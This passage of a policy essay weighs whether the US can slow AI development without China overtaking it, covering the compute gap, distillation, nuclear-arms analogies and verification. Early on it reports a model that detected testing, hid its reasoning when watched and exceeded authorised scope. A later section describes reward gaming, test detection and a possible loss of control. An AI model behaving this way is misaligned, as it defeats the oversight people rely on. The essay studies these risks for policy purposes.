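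The pauses also achieved less than their length suggests. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised. OpenAI did show restraint, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A better test of that restraint would be a dangerous model that followed its users' instructions and would sell well.

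Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He seems to think each company can decide for itself when to wait. For short delays, this avoids the argument that companies have to keep racing, but it leaves open what a company should do if it expects to lose customers by waiting.

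The plan for embedded evaluators went ahead. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment. On 29 September the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord that recommended similar steps but was not legally binding, and in November Amodei wrote that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Zvi thinks the companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with arms inspectors.

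Amodei now wants a law as well. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and proposed letting the government block the release of a model that fails safety tests. He added that the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules. By November, his outline for legislation included speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Washington and Beijing

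U.S. and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to also discuss pacing AI development. Trump had just called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

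The summit in Washington that month produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise of further talks. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

He also told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* later estimated the gap at six to seven months. Either way, a lead is a strange reason to refuse to slow down, since a country that is ahead has more time to spare than one that is level or behind. If China does want America to slow down, the two countries have something to bargain over, although China may not be willing to slow down in return.

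On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their new dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

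Nothing announced at Shenzhen limits how fast either country develops AI. The governments started with steps that reveal little, since a country can report an accident or explain how it tests models without showing how advanced its best model is. That probably made agreement easier, but it also means the talks have hardly tested the fourth premise.

China's public position is that AI needs international control, on terms that do not hold China back. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise it. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, saw Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's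 AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had given it grounds for this view by asking for both cooperation and tighter chip controls in the essay.

These statements don't show whether China would slow down if America did. Beijing can sincerely want AI under control and still refuse to accept second place. It also risks little by calling for cooperation while America refuses to slow down.

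### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics say that American companies talk about China to avoid regulation. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superhuman AI. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries were scrapping safeguards to gain a lead that would not last, because AI capabilities spread within months, and that this would endanger them all.

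Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on another paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of talk of an AI race. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators who were questioning him about a privacy scandal that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had pushed for closer work with the military, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon's request for AI money had risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done.

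Transformer grants that some people who talk this way are sincere, and the rivalry with China is real. China's government set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of chips is holding them back. A Chinese security analyst compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening swords. These are signs that people in China also feel they are in a contest, but they do not show that it is a race to superintelligence, a claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes, or that regulating AI would mean losing it.

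Amodei faces the opposite accusation, that he exaggerates the danger of AI to protect his company's position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would burden newcomers and entrench Anthropic. It adds that METR, a leading evaluator, gets money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

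A company can profit from talk of a race and from talk of slowing down, so its motives are a poor guide to whether either is right. A more useful question is who would lose from the policies it asks for. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals and the American firms that sell chips, but would hurt Anthropic very little. A binding limit on the speed of AI development would hurt Anthropic a great deal if it applied while the company was ahead, so Amodei's support for one is better evidence that he means what he says.

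## Would China overtake the United States if American AI slowed?

Amodei's plan for pacing limits any slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead over China. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This treats the lead as a fixed number of months by which America can slow down. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. How much depends on the size of the gap and on how much of China's progress comes from America.

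### The measured gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch measures the gap on each day as the time since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model is on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four months to 14, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

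The average covers only 2023 to 2025. It may also understate the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with a margin of error wide enough to include the scores of American models from February and April 2025.

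The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to define China's lag. One is how long ago American AI was at China's current level, which is what Epoch measures. The other is how long China will take to reach America's current level. The argument for racing depends on the second, which nobody can measure because it depends on how many chips and researchers each side will have.

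Several newer estimates appeared in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported one from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported one from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations described a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of the estimates compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this comparison is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries.

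| Source of estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | Chinese open models and closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| American and British governments | Kimi K3 and American models, on cyber skills | About 6 |

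It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a developer that copies the leader can improve faster than the leader only until it catches up. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

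Rankings also change with each release. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for the best American one, and that China's lag might grow to nine months.

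### How much of China's progress comes from America

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, though the ratio depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that America has about five times as much computing power as China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

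According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that that 16-fold advantage should put America about 13 months ahead, based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measured.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings from parity. If the doublings are worth equal amounts of time, each is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation would then be worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes it.

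The result depends heavily on the size of the American advantage in computing. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months, and a fivefold one about 7.5 months. The measured gap is 6.5 months, so distillation would account for a difference of only about four months in the first case and one month in the second. A smaller advantage in computing would therefore imply that Chinese laboratories depend less on American models.

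There is little direct evidence about distillation. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. Ho found similar gains on some tests but much smaller ones on others. He guesses that distillation saves a laboratory several times its computing power, though not ten times. His guess fits the institute's figure, but both rely partly on the same DeepSeek experiments. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has co-written a report for the institute, so his estimate may not be independent either.

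Chinese developers collect answers from American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a lot of distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, and finds that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. China denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models.

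ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories gain slightly more than 6.5 months from following American ones, because they also benefit in other ways. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data far more cheaply and use methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk calls all these benefits "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

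Some Chinese executives also think copying limits how far they can get. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to get ahead. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

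### A six-month delay in releases

If American companies kept building models at full speed but held each one back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model. ChinaTalk concludes that this delay would probably preserve America's true lead and might increase it.

The table shows the calculation, using ChinaTalk's estimate that American companies already hold back their models for about two months. The middle column assumes that the delay does not slow China at all, and the last column assumes that it slows China by the full six months.

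| Gap in months | Now | Delay, China not slowed | Delay, China fully slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released American models behind unreleased ones | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Chinese models behind unreleased American ones | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Chinese models behind released American ones | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The last column is probably too optimistic. China would be about fifteen months behind if it learned nothing from America, but during a delay it could still learn from older models. The result is likely to be somewhere in between, with America's true lead growing while its lead in released models shrinks. Anyone who judged the race by those models would then think China was catching up, and might demand an end to the delay.

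China does not overtake America in either case. But delaying releases does not slow AI development, because the models keep getting more capable inside the companies. It would also do nothing to prevent accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### A cut in computing power

A limit on the computing power used for AI development would slow American progress. If that computing power doubles every 3.25 months, halving it would shorten the American lead by about three months. The figures in the table are for a single cut, after which both countries' computing power grows as fast as before.

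| Computing power American laboratories use | Lead from computing alone | Gap if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Gap if copying recovers half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

The last column is more realistic, because a laboratory gains less from copying a leader that is only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to erase much of the lead but not all of it. But if America's advantage in computing is really fivefold, halving it would leave a lead of only about four months, even before accounting for any copying.

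Most safety rules would shorten the American lead by far less than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety proposals at 1% to 2%. If that means losing 2% of computing power, the United States would lose about three days of its lead.

A permanent cap on American computing power would be riskier than a single cut, because the American lead would shrink every month if China's computing power continued to grow.

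The riskiest case for America is a complete halt. Chinese laboratories could keep copying the American models that were already public, and might catch up in about seven months. They would then have no newer American models to copy. Without copying, they would have needed about 13 months to catch up, so moving ahead might take them up to six more months, or less if what they had copied also improved their own research. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than a seven-month lead, and even one year would use up most of a 13-month lead.

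### Where the estimate could fail

These calculations assume that holding back a model also holds back what Chinese laboratories could learn from it, but ideas can spread without the model. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other, and sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, several other laboratories built their own within months. A delay would limit distillation more than it would limit this kind of learning.

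Theft is a larger danger. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an unreleased model, China would gain within a day what a six-month delay was meant to withhold, much as espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner. Such a theft would be more valuable the longer companies held back their best models.

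Chinese laboratories could also find ways to do more with fewer chips, and DeepSeek has already found important ones. Ho doubts that Chinese laboratories will find such methods faster than American laboratories, which can run more experiments and pay much higher salaries, but he doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Access to chips may matter most, because each doubling of Chinese computing power would halve America's advantage, just as halving American computing power would. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, mostly through data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. If American laboratories used fewer chips, Chinese companies might rent the spare ones, so the American government would have to tighten controls on access to chips while slowing its own companies. China is less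 likely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions* reports that China has a prototype of the advanced machine needed to make them, but that it has not yet produced a working chip.

The estimate may soon be tested. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and the American government has tightened rules on renting chips abroad. If distillation is worth half the lead, the gap should grow over the next year even though America has not slowed. The result will be hard to interpret, because both measures took effect at about the same time. Anthropic also expects distillers to find ways around its defences. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code it produces and the steps it takes. Chinese laboratories can therefore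 still copy coding skills, which are also the most useful for building better AI.

### What China wants

Whether China would overtake the United States depends on its intentions as well as the size of the gap. Mahmood (2026) argues in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that China wants to pass the United States by 2030 and has turned to theft because it cannot win fairly. Some Chinese developers do aim to lead the world, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could do so within three to five years. Ho sees signs in China's latest five-year plan that the government is becoming more interested in artificial general intelligence.

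Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's national AI programmes aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) notes that China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 covers adoption as well as model quality. Chinese laboratories also give away most of their best models, which would be odd if they expected the first superintelligence to give its developer a decisive advantage.

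The best evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence may be its response to being allowed to buy more chips. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government racing to superintelligence would probably have bought as many as it could. But Beijing may also have thought it could not win a long race with chips that Washington could cut off.

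Both readings may be right, with some companies racing while the state cares more about factories. The first premise is partly true because China is building advanced AI, whether or not it is trying to build superintelligence. The second premise, that China will continue whatever America does, is also only partly true. China would keep developing AI for economic reasons even if America stopped, but probably more slowly. If the government mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would have less reason to spend heavily on taking a lead that America gave up, although it could change its mind once the lead was within reach.

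### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and many said America should first extend its lead with tighter controls on chips and distillation. She argues that if nobody names a sufficient lead, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

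In her view the obstacle is mostly psychological. When tests show China behind, people point to something else that might help it catch up, and she thinks these advantages are often irrelevant or exaggerated:

- **Talent.** Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
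- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

She warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements, as American analysts did during the missile gap. Some people who stress the race don't act as if every month mattered. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But while he held that post, he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers using American technology, though his company also profits from the sales.

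Qian is right that Washington has no agreed threshold, but it could set one. The lead has to cover the length of the slowdown, minus however long the slowdown also delays China, plus a margin for error. On the estimates above, America's lead is already long enough for a slowdown of a few months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks is achievable would work as a threshold if people agreed on a figure before America reached it.

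Others think no slowdown is worth the risk, because the United States could never regain a lost lead. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, predicts that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". The argument for a permanent lead is that AI has begun to do AI research, and if better AI speeds up each further improvement, whoever is ahead could pull away. Ho thinks this could widen the gap between companies with more and less computing power, even if their shares of the chips stayed the same.

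This mechanism does not by itself make a lead permanent. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, they will stay six months apart however fast progress becomes, but with faster progress the leader's systems might be far more capable than its rival's. For the lead to last, the leader would have to use that advantage to hold its rival back or keep it from copying. So far China has stayed within months of America by copying, despite having far fewer chips. If America fell behind, it could also copy, and it would have more chips to do so.

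There is also little evidence yet that using AI to do AI research has sped up progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster growth since its Mythos models, but Epoch's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The report adds that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because experiments would still need chips and discoveries may become harder to make.

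If automation does start to speed up progress, the risk of slowing down without China will depend on what America slows. Delaying releases would let its automated research continue. The slowdown that Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter most want is a limit on automated research. That would give up the advantage that Ho describes, and would be the most dangerous kind of slowdown to attempt alone.

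## Where does the comparison between AI and weapons hold, and where does it fail?

People who argue about whether the United States can safely slow AI development often reason from the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found through scholarly databases and the web, that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on that history. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. Her sample therefore consists mostly of works by people who already thought nuclear history had lessons for AI, so it is better evidence of how they use the comparison than of whether the comparison is sound.

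Writers on AI use the comparison with nuclear weapons in three main ways. Some borrow concepts from it. During the Cold War, "mutual assured destruction" meant that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters each state from making a bid for superintelligence. Others draw warnings from it. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Others cite the Baruch Plan because it shows that governments once seriously discussed handing a dangerous technology to an international body.

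Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to be much like a nuclear weapon, and that we can also learn from the differences. For example, many authors who considered an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI decided that nobody could simply copy the existing agency, partly because software is harder to track than uranium.

She is right about these uses, but the racing argument requires AI and weapons to be more alike. It uses the past to predict what will happen if one country stops, so any difference that affects one of its four premises matters.

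### Is it an arms race?

According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. The $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024 was still only about 0.2% of its budget.

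Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, rejected the label for a different reason in a 2023 essay for Time, *AI is not an arms race*. She argued that a country can win an arms race, but the AI itself might win a race to build superintelligence.

The "arms race" label fits competition in military AI, such as autonomous weapons. But dropping the label elsewhere doesn't answer the racing argument, which applies to any dangerous technology. Scharre's point about budgets doesn't settle whether coming second would be dangerous. Grace's objection matters more, because it means coming first might not be safe either.

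### A product that anyone can copy

Companies sell AI, unlike hydrogen bombs. This strengthens the premise that a rival will keep developing it, because China would want AI in its factories and hospitals even if America had none.

AI's mix of civilian and military uses makes an arms control agreement harder to check. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same and run through the whole economy, so inspectors could learn little without seeing industrial and military secrets.

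The commercial spread of AI weakens the premise that coming second is worse. If AI changes economies gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, other countries can adopt it and keep up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the leading country might then not gain a decisive military advantage.

Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments ran the atomic projects. Congress could restrain all American AI companies at once. But Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, warns in the same volume that companies have their own timelines and incentives, which can make it harder for governments to signal restraint to other countries.

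Competition between companies also makes building more dangerous for both sides. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better-organised testing explains part of the change.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model is also easy to copy, so a thief who steals its weights can run as many copies as his chips allow. Brundage cites RAND researchers' finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. If they are right, a rival could quickly erase a lead by stealing the weights, which makes coming second less serious and racing for a lead less useful. Copying also increases the danger when both sides build, because nobody can recall weights once they are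 public.

Finally, AI may advance faster than governments can negotiate, which strengthens the premise that no checkable agreement can be reached in time. In the invented example for Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret programme had a 20% chance of finishing before the next check, and the deal held if the other side had at least a 34% chance of detecting it. If faster progress raised the chance of finishing to 30%, the other side would need a 67% chance of detection. If the chance of finishing rose above about 38%, the deal would fail even if the other side caught every unfinished programme, because too many would finish first. More frequent checks would lower the chance of finishing between them, so an AI agreement would probably need almost continuous monitoring.

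### Losing control

Weapons sometimes harm the country that makes them, as when anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, but a battleship could not take over the navy that operated it. People who build superintelligence might lose control of it, meaning they could no longer stop it from acting in ways they did not intend.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of an AI race between the United States and China:

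1. The United States could lose the race.
2. The race could cause a war.
3. Humans could lose control of AI.

They see the risk of war as familiar from earlier arms races, though AI would add to it. Faster military systems would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to software, as the Soviet "dead hand" system gives a precedent for doing. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

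A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might even attack to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a country might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

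Loss of control could begin with ordinary training. Developers reward an AI for behaviour that only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well, its developers largely don't know why, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The system may act differently once people are using it, and recent models can often detect tests. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system might resist its operators without being hostile to them.

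Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI might not be able to defeat human attempts to stop it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity was large or that there was none. The misbehaviour of current systems shows that developers cannot fully control what they train, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

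A country that wins the AI race could still be endangered by its own system. Biological weapons are the nearest precedent among weapons, since a disease can spread back to the country that released it. The Soviet Union built them anyway, so danger to the builder does not guarantee restraint.

The atomic bomb briefly raised a similar danger when some physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton had feared in 1942 that Germany would soon be bombing America, yet he later recalled answering that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn, and the project continued, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

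### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

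If both assumptions are true, a government that sees its rival close to superintelligence has reason to attack the rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- The rival might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then there would be no reason to race against it.
- The racing state might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide.
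- The rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Theft creates a similar dilemma. If the rival can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if the rival can't, it has more reason to attack.

If AI could give its builder a decisive military lead, losing control of it would be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its builder's army. Loss of control would also be more likely. Gaining such a lead would probably require very fast progress, since rivals could otherwise see it coming and keep pace, and fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.

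Katzke and Futerman add a fourth danger to the three that Rendall and colleagues list. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy at home.

An advocate of racing can reject the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but that also removes the main reason to race. The trap argument is therefore strong against anyone who thinks the winner would take everything. It is weaker against someone who thinks coming second would be harmful but bearable, for example because a rival would be first to find weaknesses in American software. On that view, there is less reason to race, but racing is also less dangerous.

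Katzke and Futerman show with an example that racing can be rational even with both assumptions. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now with a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. A government that thinks Chinese domination is as bad as human extinction will build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk.

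The example depends on treating those two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that an American success would do no harm and would stop China from building its own. The United States should then build only if Chinese domination would be at least 44% as bad as extinction. With a 1% chance of losing control for each country, the threshold would fall to 4%. With a 20% chance, domination would have to be as bad as extinction. People who agree about China may therefore disagree about racing only because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

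Katzke and Futerman think that two states that both fear a race enough are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. That threshold depends on their choice of 10 for mutual restraint, but a low threshold explains why they think an agreement could survive with imperfect checks.

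### The replies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason for the United States to build a large lead. It could then use part of that lead to work on safety, and its strong position would help it set up an international safety regime. He also feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, in which case coming second might be nearly as bad as extinction.

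Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable but doubt the plan. The plan requires China not to attack while America builds its lead, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use the lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. She argues that uncertainty causes more crises than power does, so the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions. She assumes governments could see one another's test results and use of computing power. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, and a leader who learns that a rival is close may cut safety tests. Her argument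 is also mainly about wars between states, so it does little to address the fear of losing control of AI.

James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a nuclear power could protect its missiles with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network, and an attacker could never rehearse a strike on all of them. If he is right, the United States and China could each tolerate coming second and would have much less reason to race. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that grows when more countries build AI.

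Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Karl Mueller, a third contributor to the volume, adds that governments act on what they believe. Leaders who wrongly expect AI to defeat nuclear forces may still race or attack.

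### Can anyone check an AI agreement?

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that a pause in AI development would be harder to verify than a missile treaty. They write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that the chips and data also have ordinary uses. A developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Governments also needed decades to build the monitoring systems and trust behind agreements such as the INF Treaty, and Favaro and Clark doubt there will be as much time for AI.

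The INF record is a little more encouraging. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to put sensors at factory gates less than three years after resuming talks in 1985. But they already had satellites and earlier treaties to build on, and the Soviet leader wanted a deal.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It says a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. A general pause would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

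In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) gave his own views on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations. He agreed with Anthropic's warning but thought the company had understated the obstacles. Its paper never mentioned China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without China. He also argued that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips and physically monitoring their use. In support, he quoted Anthropic as saying that computing power would determine the pace of progress. That sentence was about AI that fully automates its own development, not about a pause, but his point about chips holds without it.

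Chips are the most promising thing to check because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Yonadav Shavit described one way to do it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
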